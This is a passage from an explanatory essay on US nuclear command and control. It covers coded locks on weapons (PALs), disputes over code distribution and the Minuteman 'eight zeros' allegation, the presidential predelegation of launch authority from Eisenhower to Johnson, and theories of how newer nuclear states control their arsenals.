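| Category D | 6 digits | Bombs, the Lance missile, artillery shells | Several codes, which can unlock different groups of weapons, run training exercises or disable the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Newer versions of the B61 bomb | As Category D, with a longer code; repeated wrong entries disable the weapon |

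The public lists have no Category E, and accounts differ on some details, such as whether Category A took four digits or five.

A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values. Someone who could try one every ten seconds, without limit, would get through them all in about 28 hours. At that pace, a six-digit code would take up to 116 days and a 12-digit code more than 300,000 years. Limiting the number of tries helps far more than adding a digit or two. If a lock allowed, say, ten attempts, the chance of guessing the code would be one in 1,000 with four digits and one in 100,000 with six.

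Both improvements have drawbacks. A longer code is harder to send over a poor radio link and easier to mistype. A limit on tries lets a frightened crew disable its own weapon by entering too many wrong codes, and a saboteur could do the same on purpose. A disabled Category D or F weapon has to go back to the factory. According to a declassified Energy Department summary, a Category D lock can hold six unlock codes, so headquarters can release one group of weapons and leave others locked. But if any of the six will open a given weapon, a guess is six times as likely to succeed.

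Custodians can make a stolen code list useless by rekeying, or changing the codes in, every weapon on it. They also have to get the new codes to everyone who might need them, because a unit that had only the old codes could not unlock its weapons during an attack.

### Guessing the code and going round the lock

PAL designers had to prevent people from bypassing the lock as well as from picking it. Peter Stein and Feaver compared this problem in 1987 to car theft, where a thief without a key can pick the ignition lock or connect the wires behind it. A lock with a trillion possible codes is worthless if someone can open the weapon's case and join the two wires that the lock keeps apart.

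Designers simply attached the early PALs to the weapon's electrical circuits, but soon recognised that a knowledgeable person could wire round them. They then buried the lock so deep that nobody could reach it without taking the weapon apart. In 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory gave up on an indestructible lock and tried instead to make the weapon unusable if anyone interfered with the lock. By 1964 they had shown that the method worked, and Category D and F PALs use it. A protective skin around the lock or the whole weapon detects an intrusion, and the weapon then disables itself.

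Stein and Feaver reported a belief that this protection would defeat even a thief with the weapon's drawings and the skills of a national laboratory. One weapons designer compared bypassing a modern PAL to removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of its safety manual, more modestly describes PALs as able to "delay" a deliberate, unauthorised detonation. A delay could give troops time to recapture the weapon, but it does not guarantee that a detonation will be prevented. Outsiders cannot test either claim.

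The protective skin also makes the always requirement harder to meet, because any false alarm would turn the weapon into a dud, perhaps during a war. The skin has to react to a thief's tools but not to rough handling, cold or the radiation from a nearby nuclear explosion.

Explanations of how a modern PAL blocks detonation are largely speculative. Outside experts have suggested that the code might serve as a key that decrypts information the weapon needs to fire properly, such as the timing of its detonators. A thief who bypassed the lock would then still lack that information. Others have imagined a mechanical scrambler that connects the right wires only when its parts are in the right positions. No declassified document confirms either design. Agnew's memorandum shows that the prototype interrupted the arming circuits. Don Cotter, the former Sandia engineer and Pentagon official, wrote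 in 1987 that later models used "cryptological techniques", but he did not explain which.

### The fear that the code would not arrive

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and soon to command NATO's forces, explained the military's objection in September 1962 at a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). He accepted that locks were useful where foreign troops might get hold of the weapons, but he worried that locks introduced in a hurry could in effect disarm American troops holding their own weapons. Communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous", he told the committee, and he did not want those troops to find their weapons inoperative because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters or the lines had failed.

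The committee had seen evidence for this fear. Holifield reminded Lemnitzer that one base had depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris, and that the committee had recommended a private short-wave radio network. Lemnitzer replied that new systems would be working before the end of the year.

Wiesner had anticipated part of the objection. He argued that the simple hardware would not make a weapon less reliable, and that the remaining difficulty was communication and management. A unit under control needs an order before it may fire, and headquarters can usually send the code by the same route as the order. Suppose a message has a 90 per cent chance of getting through a damaged network. A unit that is sent the order and the code in one message is no worse off than a unit with unlocked weapons that is sent the order alone. If the order and the code travel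 separately, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of arriving, the unit can fire only 81 per cent of the time.

Wiesner's argument fails when no message arrives at all. A crew with an unlocked weapon can still use it, either on its own judgement or on authority that a president has given its commander in advance, but a crew with a locked weapon and no code cannot. Narang calls this "failing impotent". The dispute over PALs was therefore partly about who should be able to use nuclear weapons when no orders came from the leadership, though Lemnitzer spoke mainly of broken communications.

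Officials could reduce the problem by choosing who held the codes. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold them, and that readiness would be unchanged if the American officer guarding the weapon did. In a crisis, Washington could release the codes to the field, restoring the old arrangement. Cotter described the same choice 25 years later. Giving the codes to too many people weakened control, but if they were kept in too few places, they might not survive an attack. He reported that planners had given survival a high priority. The codes are fairly widely distributed, though not to the officers in charge of individual weapons.

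The codes that the president carries prove the president's identity to the officers who receive an order to use nuclear weapons, but unlike PAL codes, they do not unlock the weapons. Feaver recounts that Jimmy Carter once left his codes in a suit that went to the dry cleaner. Anyone who found them would still have needed the PAL codes to unlock a weapon.

The Joint Committee, which had done the most to start the programme, agreed with Lemnitzer about American weapons. Holifield wanted locks to guard against saboteurs and what he called a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable allied country, and he complained that the administration had gone further than the committee had expected. Officials in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon had pressed for all NATO forces to be treated alike, which Holifield thought was a mistake. He pointed out that when the government decided not to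 give allied alert aircraft one type of bomb, it had also taken that bomb away from American alert units.

### Dispersal

The armed forces eventually came to support PALs because locks made it easier to get permission to disperse weapons in a crisis. In peacetime, nuclear weapons sit in a small number of guarded stores, which an enemy can locate and destroy. Moving them to many sites makes them much harder to destroy, but each site then has fewer guards and is closer to whoever might seize it. Leaders who worry about losing control of unlocked weapons will hesitate to disperse them, perhaps until it is too late. If the weapons are locked, leaders can order the move early and hold back the codes. A code can reach a unit by radio in seconds, while a convoy of warheads might take hours and be exposed to attack all the way.

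The Army's atomic mines show the danger of having no such lock. Frank Camm, an officer who planned the Army's use of nuclear weapons from 1957, described the problem in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Frank Camm, 1987* (1987). Engineers planned to place the mines in bridge foundations and detonate them as Soviet troops crossed. In theory, this worked while American policy was to use nuclear weapons from the start of a war. Once the Kennedy administration wanted to fight with conventional weapons first, permission to detonate the mines might come late or never. The Soviets could then overrun the bridge, capture the mine and perhaps use it themselves.

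A lock would not have prevented the capture, but it could have made the captured mine useless for as long as the lock held. While locked, the mine also could not have blown up the bridge. Dispersing locked weapons protects them against a surprise attack on their stores, but their use then depends on getting a message to many scattered units in wartime. Whether this helps the always requirement on balance depends on whether the loss of the stores or the failure of the radio links is more likely, and military commanders in the 1960s had reason to fear both.

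American bombers came to use a similar arrangement. Ground crews unlocked the PALs in a B-1's weapons before an alert flight took off, because the aircraft's designers had left out the equipment for entering PAL codes from the cockpit, apparently to save money. A separate coded switch on the aircraft prevented the crew from releasing an armed weapon until it received another code. This let the Air Force get its bombers off vulnerable runways without giving the crews the ability to attack.

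### Weapons at sea

The Navy kept PALs off its weapons at sea for decades. Holifield told Lemnitzer that locks on American ships would cause needless obstruction or delay, since the weapons were entirely in American hands. No foreign troops served aboard, and capture was unlikely. Submarines also had the worst communications in the force. One radio system that can reach them under water carries about one bit a minute, so even a short code takes a long time to arrive. The Navy did activate PALs in certain weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, when it brought them ashore.

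The Navy relied on people and procedures at sea. According to the National Security Archive, it insisted that many of its weapons have a removable part, which the local commander held until the decision to fire. Stevens records that the Navy found this method "intolerable" for submarine missiles because it made them less ready. Launching from a missile submarine instead required several keys, announcements over the public address system and the cooperation of most of its crew.

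These procedures protected against a rogue captain much better than against a skilled technician. A safety review of the Polaris A-3 missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the launch circuits and send a missile into powered flight. The Navy proposed a remedy, but Walske, the Pentagon official who had set the limits on accidental detonation, considered it inadequate. The Navy then had to modify equipment and procedures across the fleet at a cost of millions of dollars.

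In the late 1990s the Navy added a coded control to its missile submarines. The captain and his officers still have to agree that an order is genuine, but they now also need a key from a safe whose combination nobody on board knows until it arrives with the launch order. A crew cut off from its commanders has therefore lost the ability to launch on its own, which the exemption had preserved. Britain has not put such locks on its submarines.

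### The delay that a war between allies exposed

Installation took far longer than Wiesner had forecast. In July 1974 Greece and Turkey, both NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their soil, came close to general war over Cyprus. The former Pentagon official Thomas Reed wrote in 2004 that James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, learned at the time that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs, and that some military commanders in the quarrelling countries wanted the weapons. Reed does not appear to name the countries, but only Greece and Turkey fit. Holifield had described this danger to Lemnitzer twelve years earlier, and the programme had been given the highest national priority eleven years earlier.

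The Pentagon needed two more years to finish the job. In 1981 about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks, the oldest kind, which Wiesner had recommended only as an interim measure.

### The eight zeros

Locks on missiles in the United States had a different purpose, since no allied troops were near them. Some officers worried about their own commanders. General Horace Wade, who had served under Thomas Power at the Strategic Air Command, later said that he used to fear Power was not stable, and that Power could have launched the force under certain conditions.

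Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command, made the best-known allegation about these locks. According to Blair, Robert McNamara had coded locks installed on Minuteman missiles, but the Strategic Air Command set all the codes to 00000000 because it feared it would not have them when it needed them. Blair said that until 1977, crews had to confirm, as part of their launch checklist, that the dials showed only zeros.

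The Air Force denied this. It told the House Armed Services Committee, in a statement that *Foreign Policy* reported in 2014, that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. The natural reading is a flat denial, since the Air Force offered the statement as a rebuttal of Blair. Some readers have treated the wording as an evasion because no one has launched a Minuteman in war, so the statement could be literally true even if the dials stood at zero for years.

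Retellings do not help to decide between them. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, a student paper from MIT, repeats the story and adds that crews activated the locks nearly 20 years after installation. This cannot be right, because as late as August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off any decision on such locks until officials had studied a feasibility report. At most 14 years can therefore have passed before 1977. Elliott also notes that eight digits match no known PAL category. That is not evidence against Blair, because a PAL blocks the arming of the warhead, while the Department of Defense describes the lock on land-based missiles as a separate system that requires a code before launch.

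Blair's testimony is detailed and comes from someone who did the job, so it deserves more weight than a one-sentence denial. The Strategic Air Command's alleged motive also matches the fear that Lemnitzer voiced in 1962. Neither point proves Blair's account, and a launch checklist from before 1977 would be much better evidence. Even if the code was eight zeros, as Blair said, a lone officer could not have started a war, because two officers had to turn their keys together and a crew in another control centre had to do the same. But the zeros would have removed the only barrier that stopped the missile force from launching on its own. Wiesner's memorandum had openly allowed for a similar arrangement, in which the custodian already holds the lock's combination.

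### What the lock leaves open

A PAL in a warhead does not stop the missile from flying. A Pershing II missile with a locked warhead could still have headed for its target, and the Soviets could not have known that the warhead was inert. Stevens raised this problem in the 1980s, when the Army was about to deploy the Pershing II in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, the Army's computerised exercises ran the launch countdown to one second before take-off, and Stevens feared that someone could deliberately let it continue. He formally dissented from the deployment plan. An Army captain, John Wagner, solved the problem with a device on the first stage that needed its own coded signal.

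Locks also give little protection against the people who hold the codes. Once Washington has released the codes to units in the field, as it might in a severe crisis, the remaining safeguards are the two-person rule and the crews' discipline. The risk of unauthorised use then rises when troops are most frightened and least able to check what they hear.

A PAL cannot prevent mistaken use. If a president orders a launch because of a false warning, the order goes out with the correct codes and the locks open as designed.

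## Why did presidents give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons?

Presidents gave a few senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, a practice called predelegation, because an attack might kill the president, the only person entitled to order their use. The government had already spent several years on this problem by 1962, when General Lemnitzer worried about a less serious one, that unlocking codes might not reach the troops in a nuclear war.

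### Sole authority

*A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) traces the rule that only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons back to Harry Truman. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, Truman's defence secretary and the civilian heads of the Army and Air Force asked him to transfer the atomic bombs to the armed forces. Truman refused, telling them that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people.

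The armed forces later gained custody of the bombs, but not the authority to decide whether to use them. According to a Cold War study, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the president alone has the basic legal authority, as commander in chief, but may delegate it to subordinate officers.

Even if the president was alive, he might be unable to order retaliation because he was out of contact or because there was too little time to reach him before the attack destroyed its targets.

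Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command, argued in 1950 that senior officers had to be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. Feaver and Geers recount that he later believed he had this authority in practice. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviet Union massing its aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. That would have been a first strike on his own judgement, and nothing in the declassified instructions permits it. Putting the authority in writing also made its limits clear to such officers.

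### Air defence

The first advance authority covered weapons for shooting down bombers. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended nuclear warheads as the main armament of American air defence. Anti-aircraft weapons of the time had trouble hitting fast, high-flying aircraft, and a nuclear blast could destroy a bomber without hitting it directly. The panel wanted crews to engage the bombers as far from their targets as possible, so it also called for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". It thought the danger to people on the ground would be slight, since all the air-defence weapons together would have about the explosive power of one strategic bomb.

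Eisenhower granted the authority in April 1956, and detailed instructions followed that December. He intended to keep it secret, but General Earle Partridge, who commanded the air defences, described it to *U.S. News and World Report* in September 1957. After the *New York Times* picked up the story in 1958, the Pentagon issued clearer rules against discussing it. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), which draws on work by the historian Christopher Bright, puts air-defence weapons at up to a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal in 1961.

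Feaver and Geers consider this the easiest kind of predelegation to defend. A crew has only minutes to stop a bomber, and the defensive warhead would usually explode in American or Canadian airspace. A mistaken shot would be very serious, but it would put less pressure on the Soviet Union to escalate than an explosion on Soviet soil.

The Cuban missile crisis tested whether leaders could take back some of this authority. The rules for Florida in October 1962 allowed only conventional weapons against aircraft from Cuba. General John Gerhart, the air-defence commander, cabled the Joint Chiefs of Staff that he needed the most destructive weapons he had, and asked whether the rules overrode his existing authority. He also noted that most Nike-Hercules missile units had no conventional warheads. The Joint Chiefs kept the restriction in Florida, with an exception if a pattern of attacks elsewhere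 showed that a wider war had begun.

Four days after Gerhart's cable, a general in the Pentagon war room was still asking his staff whether the Nike-Hercules sites really had so few conventional warheads. The staff found that 34 sites had two each. The unit Gerhart had sent to Florida had conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles, so the restriction could work there. At most other sites, a commander would have had almost nothing to fire if Washington had forbidden him to use nuclear weapons.

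### From shooting down bombers to retaliation

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader authorisation. It added defence against attack from the sea, defence of American forces abroad and in international waters, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarises a draft from that February, which ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks or in defence of minor forces. The draft also limited commanders to the number and size of weapons they needed, and required them to report any use to the president at once.

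Eisenhower made the new parts of the commanders' authority conditional on detailed instructions, which the Defense Department had to write, the State Department had to agree to, and he had to approve. This took more than two years. Until the instructions were approved, only the air-defence authority was in force, although newspapers later dated the commanders' authority to 1957.

Part of the delay came from worries about allies, on whose territory many of the weapons would explode. In June 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that the instructions would leak, and that allied governments might then restrict the use of nuclear weapons or try to expel American forces. Eisenhower was more worried about how far down the authority would go. Giving it to a "local commander", he said, "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation.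 He wanted only six or seven senior commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, reviewed the next draft that September and found several places where a commander could read it too broadly. His analysis, *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, quotes the draft's definition of an attack as a major hostile assault that posed an immediate and vital military threat to the country or to major American forces. One of the draft's examples was a single submerged submarine trying to enter a major American port. Another clause let commanders assume that any unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc. Lay asked whether it might come from a Middle Eastern country instead.

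He also noticed that the draft allowed commanders to strike "all elements of the attacking forces", including those inside Soviet-bloc territory. This counted as defence, but a commander with long-range weapons could use the same clause to bomb the enemy's homeland, which would amount to retaliation. A commander could therefore start a strategic nuclear war without exceeding his authority.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that Eisenhower raised a similar objection at a meeting on 19 December 1958. He asked whether the instructions applied only if the enemy used nuclear weapons. Gordon Gray, his national security adviser, said they covered any attack, nuclear or not, that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. Eisenhower then asked whether, if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would suddenly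 decide he had to destroy targets on land to save the rest of his fleet. He also mentioned the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft had sunk in China in 1937 without starting a war. He did not want an incident like that to grow into a major one.

Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, assured him that the paper set out only principles, and that the president would approve each commander's instructions separately. Eisenhower did not pursue the subject, but he kept the paper for further study instead of signing it that day.

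### What the instructions allowed

The final general instructions are dated from 28 January 1959 to 12 May 1960 because Eisenhower kept revising them. In late 1959 he also approved separate orders to individual commanders, including the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven officers, all with three or four stars, had such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The 1957 authorisation had allowed the authority to be passed down to the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. By December 1958, according to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower was anxious that nobody should pass it down even to that level, for instance to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval.

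*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the attacks that could trigger this advance authority: a submarine missile launch against the United States, an air attack on a major American force, a major assault on an area abroad that major American forces occupied, and a nuclear attack on the United States.

The size of an attack mattered more in this list than the kind of weapon used. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, and the American commander in Europe could not reach the president, he could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. Burr notes that Eisenhower had reservations about this, but that it fitted NATO's plans, which called for early nuclear use in a major European war. Eisenhower also found the risk tolerable because he believed Soviet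 leaders would not knowingly choose their own destruction.

The authority was also temporary. The order to the Strategic Air Command, reproduced with many deletions in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, made it effective only until the commander could communicate with the president or a lawful successor. The commander was to wait for the president's order before retaliating for an attack on the United States, unless communications had become impossible. The corresponding order to the Atlantic Command required its commander to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. Missiles could not be recalled, so the lapse of his authority could have stopped a missile strike only before launch.

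Each commander also had to ensure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself, and in November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, then about to become defence secretary, to brief the commanders so that they all understood both the letter and the spirit of them. He also insisted on approving any supplementary guidance. These precautions left less room for misreading, but they were all instructions to people, and no device checked whether the president was really out of reach.

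### When silence counted as an attack

Eisenhower wanted it to be "very clear" that a commander whose telephones were dead "knew in fact" that a nuclear attack had taken place. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* records part of the procedure for establishing this. The commander had to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and, when the time came, try them all. He could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only after establishing that communication was impossible.

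This was a demanding test, but it still allowed a commander to infer an attack from silence. The reliability of that inference depended on how likely an attack was before the silence began. In a hypothetical example, all channels to Washington fail for ordinary reasons on one day in 1,000, and an attack would cut all of them half the time. If the chance of an attack is one in 100,000 on a quiet day and one in 100 during a crisis, total silence would mean an attack about once in 200 times on the quiet day and about five times in six during the crisis.

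The rule was therefore fairly reliable in a crisis but very unreliable otherwise, and a commander who had lost contact had to judge for himself whether he was in a crisis. Even in the crisis, broken equipment alone would have caused one in six total silences.

### Ellsberg's account of the Pacific

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, studied nuclear command in the Pacific in 1959 and 1960 as a RAND Corporation analyst. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he wrote that authority had spread further than the White House intended. Officers told him that Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, had a letter from Eisenhower allowing him to use nuclear weapons if he lost contact with Washington in a crisis. According to Ellsberg, Felt had given similar authority to subordinates, including the commander of the Seventh Fleet. Ellsberg also wrote that radio links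 between Washington and Hawaii were down for part of an average day.

The declassified papers show that Eisenhower did authorise senior commanders in this way, which supports the first part of this account in general terms, but they neither confirm nor refute the rest. The Seventh Fleet is a numbered fleet, so its commander was senior enough to receive authority under the 1957 authorisation. But Eisenhower wanted to approve any such step himself, and no public document shows that he approved this one. Ellsberg was a well-placed witness, though he published the memoir more than half a century later and relied in part on what others had told him. If he was right about the radio links, officers in the Pacific often met the condition of being out of contact for reasons unrelated to war.

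### What Kennedy and Johnson kept

On 19 January 1961, the day before Kennedy took office, Eisenhower and his aide Andrew Goodpaster showed him the contents of the president's emergency satchel, including a book that held the advance authorisations. Eleven days later McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president could start a "thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place through the crises over Berlin and Cuba.

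Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had turned against predelegation by January 1963. He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and wanted only the president to decide on a response. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) suggests that his mind may have been changed by the Cuban missile crisis, at the height of which the Air Force test-fired a long-range missile. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of the predelegation instructions. Censors removed the one observation his memorandum made about them.

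Bundy summarised the updated instructions for Johnson that September in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). The instructions covered four emergencies.

| Emergency | What commanders could attack | Duty to contact the president |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | Military targets in the air or at sea | None, if the delay would stop them from preventing the attack |
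| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | Military targets in the air or at sea | None, if the delay would stop them from preventing the attack |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, to which they would retaliate | The Soviet Union, with strategic weapons | Every effort |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Every effort consistent with preserving the command |

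Bundy observed that commanders had the most freedom where the explosions would hit only military forces, high in the atmosphere or on the open sea. He traced this to Eisenhower's belief that such use was much less serious. The ban on striking the Soviet Union in reply to an assault abroad was also meant to keep a battle over Berlin, for example, from becoming a general nuclear war by default. But the condition in the last row did not always apply, because a commander about to lose his forces could stop trying to reach the president.

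Bundy was writing during an election campaign. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, had spoken publicly about predelegation, and Johnson had denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

### The 1968 revision

The instructions were code-named Furtherance by 1964. On 14 October 1968, Johnson's advisers told him that the instructions needed to change. Clark Clifford, the new defence secretary, explained that if the president was dead or missing, the existing orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting with the President* (1968) record his proposal that commanders would strike one country or the other, could limit the response if the attack was small or accidental, and would answer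 a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the old arrangement "dangerous". The Joint Chiefs supported the change, and Johnson approved it the next day.

Clifford's description does not quite match the summary Johnson had received in 1964, in which Bundy mentioned retaliation only against the Soviet Union. The war plan probably explains the difference. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, points out that from the early 1960s the plan allowed a president to spare particular countries by ordering a "withhold". The 1964 instructions apparently contained no such order for China. If so, a commander who carried out the plan without a president would have attacked China by default.

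Flexible options in a war plan are of little use to a commander whose instructions do not include them. Eisenhower went over the wording of the instructions for years, asking whether commanders would know when to act. But for at least four years under Johnson, commanders who followed their instructions on what to do next could have killed vast numbers of people in a country that had not attacked.

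The revision also increased the number of people who might use this authority. The four commanders with the largest nuclear responsibilities, including the one in the Pacific, received rules for passing their "personal authority" to someone else if they were unavailable. This was a sensible precaution because an enemy attack could kill a commander as well as the president.

### The case for predelegation

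Predelegation removes the incentive for a decapitation strike, because the Soviet Union would gain nothing by killing the president in Washington if several commanders could still retaliate. Suppose an attack has an 80 per cent chance of silencing any one person with authority to retaliate, and these chances are independent because the people are far apart. If only the president had that authority, the attack would prevent retaliation 80 per cent of the time. If seven commanders had it too, the attack would silence all eight people only about 17 per cent of the time.

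Advance authority may also reduce the risk of mistaken use, since a president who knows that others can act if he cannot is able to wait for better evidence instead of acting on a first, doubtful warning.

Feaver and Geers add some practical advantages. Predelegation keeps retaliation lawful, because the advance instructions stand in for the order the president would have given. Presidents can make the terms as strict or loose as they like and can resume control once communications return. Predelegation also costs essentially nothing, whereas a communications network that could survive every imaginable attack would be prohibitively expensive even if engineers could build it.

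### The case against it

Giving the seven commanders advance authority also adds seven people whose misjudgement or disobedience could start a nuclear war. Locks cannot restrain them, because predelegation exists for the case in which no code can arrive from above. Feaver and Geers conclude that a commander with advance authority must hold everything needed for a valid launch order, and must therefore be able to make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. Predelegation thus required the president to trust his senior commanders, and Eisenhower had great confidence in his.

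Even a loyal commander would have to decide with poor information. His authority takes effect when he loses contact with Washington, which also cuts him off from warning data, intelligence and any messages from the enemy. He might see his own fleet destroyed but not know whether the rest of the world was at peace. His priorities may also differ from a president's. Feaver and Geers note that civilian leaders might accept the loss of a base or a fleet to avoid a wider war, while the officer responsible for it would feel pressure to use his weapons before he lost them.

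Secrecy weakens the argument from deterrence, because instructions an enemy has never heard of give him no reason to give up a decapitation strike. Burr reports that the broader instructions were so secret that even analysts writing top-secret studies of the command system's vulnerability could not freely discuss the instructions. The earliest scholarly reference he found is from 1983. Johnson's denial in 1964, if Moscow believed it, made a decapitation strike look more attractive than it was.

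The policy was not completely secret, however. Partridge had described the air-defence authority in print, LeMay's successor Thomas Power told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons, and Goldwater discussed the matter while campaigning. Soviet planners had good reason to suspect that some commanders could act alone. If they did suspect this, the policy may have deterred them despite the secrecy. American officials could not count on that effect, and they concealed the policy largely because allies and voters might object.

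A president could have announced, without naming the officers who held authority, that retaliation did not depend on his survival. Naming them would have told an enemy whom else to kill, and the announcement alone would have provided most of the deterrent benefit. But it would also have forced a public debate, which successive governments preferred to avoid, about whether Americans and their allies accepted the arrangement.

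On balance, the case for advance authority is strongest for retaliation after nuclear explosions that a commander can confirm. It is much weaker for nuclear retaliation against a conventional attack, which Eisenhower also authorized. American forces overseas could lose a battle while the president and his communications remained unharmed, and a delay of hours would not have disarmed the United States. Johnson's advisers reached much the same view in 1968.

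### The alternatives

Succession keeps the decision with civilians, but it works only if a prepared successor survives and can be reached. Johnson's arrangements departed from the legal order of succession. A military aide's notes from March 1964 show that if commanders could reach neither the president nor a vice president, power would be "in McNamara's hands". The vice presidency was vacant at the time, so the Speaker of the House was legally next in line. Officials seem to have preferred someone who knew the war plans and could be found quickly.

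Presidents Carter and Reagan invested in elaborate plans to keep the government running after an attack, partly to ensure that a lawful successor would survive. Burr regards these plans as another attempt to solve the problem that predelegation had addressed. The plans avoid leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to a general, but they are of little help in the first minutes of a surprise attack, when nobody may yet know who is alive.

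From 1961 to 1990 the Strategic Air Command kept an airborne command post flying at all times, with a general aboard, so that it could still send orders to its forces after an attack on its headquarters. The present fleet includes the E-4B, a flying command centre for national leaders, and the E-6B, which relays orders to submarines and missile crews. Wikipedia's *Nuclear command and control* lists both among the system's main facilities. But if the president has died, the general on board can legally use nuclear weapons only if a successor orders it or the president gave him the authority beforehand.

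Survivable communications help when the president is alive but cut off. In testimony that Hayes quotes, General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months. He credited a system built about 50 years earlier with many different communication pathways, and he expected the system to need replacing within about a decade. His record comes from peacetime, so it does not show how many of those pathways would survive an attack.

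Each of these alternatives covers part of what predelegation covers, and a country can combine them. With reliable links to several prepared successors, a general would very rarely have to decide alone. Those links would not help against a bomber minutes from its target, which is why air defence was the first and least disputed use of advance authority. The United States retired its last nuclear air-defence weapons in 1986, which removed the strongest practical reason for instant delegation.

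### Present practice

The government does not disclose whether any predelegation remains. Feaver and Geers cite a report that the government planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the provisions dating from the 1950s. Studies by Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer, indicate that predelegation continued at least through the late 1980s. Both accounts can be right if the revocation was partial or never took effect. When the first documents came out in 1998, the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said some elements of predelegation still existed. The White House declined to comment.

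In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) held a hearing on the authority to use nuclear weapons, the first by either chamber's foreign affairs committee since 1976. Its chairman, Bob Corker, said that no general, admiral or defence secretary had the authority to order their use. He was describing where authority lies by default, which is consistent with predelegation, because a commander acting under advance instructions would be using the president's authority rather than his own.

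Most of the public argument that year was about a president who might recklessly order a nuclear strike. Some critics of the president's sole authority want to require a second official's consent. That rule would need an exception in case an attack killed that official, and its drafters would have to decide, as Eisenhower did, when a person may act without the approval the law normally requires.

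A month after the hearing, a Strategic Command email set out the rules on presidential succession and nuclear release. The email based nuclear command authority on the statutes that determine who may exercise the powers of the presidency, according to *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026). This is consistent with a system that relies on lawful successors, but it does not rule out secret instructions for when none can be found.

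## How have other nuclear states struck the balance?

Most public knowledge of the always-never dilemma comes from the United States, which could pay for coded locks, backup communication links and airborne command posts. Later nuclear states have usually had smaller arsenals, less money and, in several cases, more reason to fear their own armies. When Feaver published *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* in 1992, reliable data on how these states controlled their weapons were scarce, so he predicted their behavior from general principles and left others to check the predictions as the facts emerged.

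### Feaver's two conditions

Assertive control reserves the ability to use nuclear weapons for central leaders, while delegative control gives it to lower-level commanders. Feaver expected a state's choice between them to depend on how quickly it must be able to use its arsenal and how much its leaders trust the military.

The need for speed, which he called "time-urgency", grows if leaders think war is likely, if an enemy could destroy their weapons or cut their communications, or if their strategy requires a rapid response. Assembling a weapon or sending a code takes time, so leaders under this pressure should delegate the authority to use weapons.

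Feaver expected leaders to delegate control to a military they trusted because it was strong and largely ran its own affairs but stayed out of politics. He expected assertive control in countries with a history of coups, or where leaders had used extraordinary measures to keep officers obedient.

A government that fears a surprise attack has a reason to delegate control of its nuclear weapons, but if it also fears a coup, it has a reason not to. Narang pointed out in 2014 that theories of this kind gave no rule for deciding which fear would prevail.

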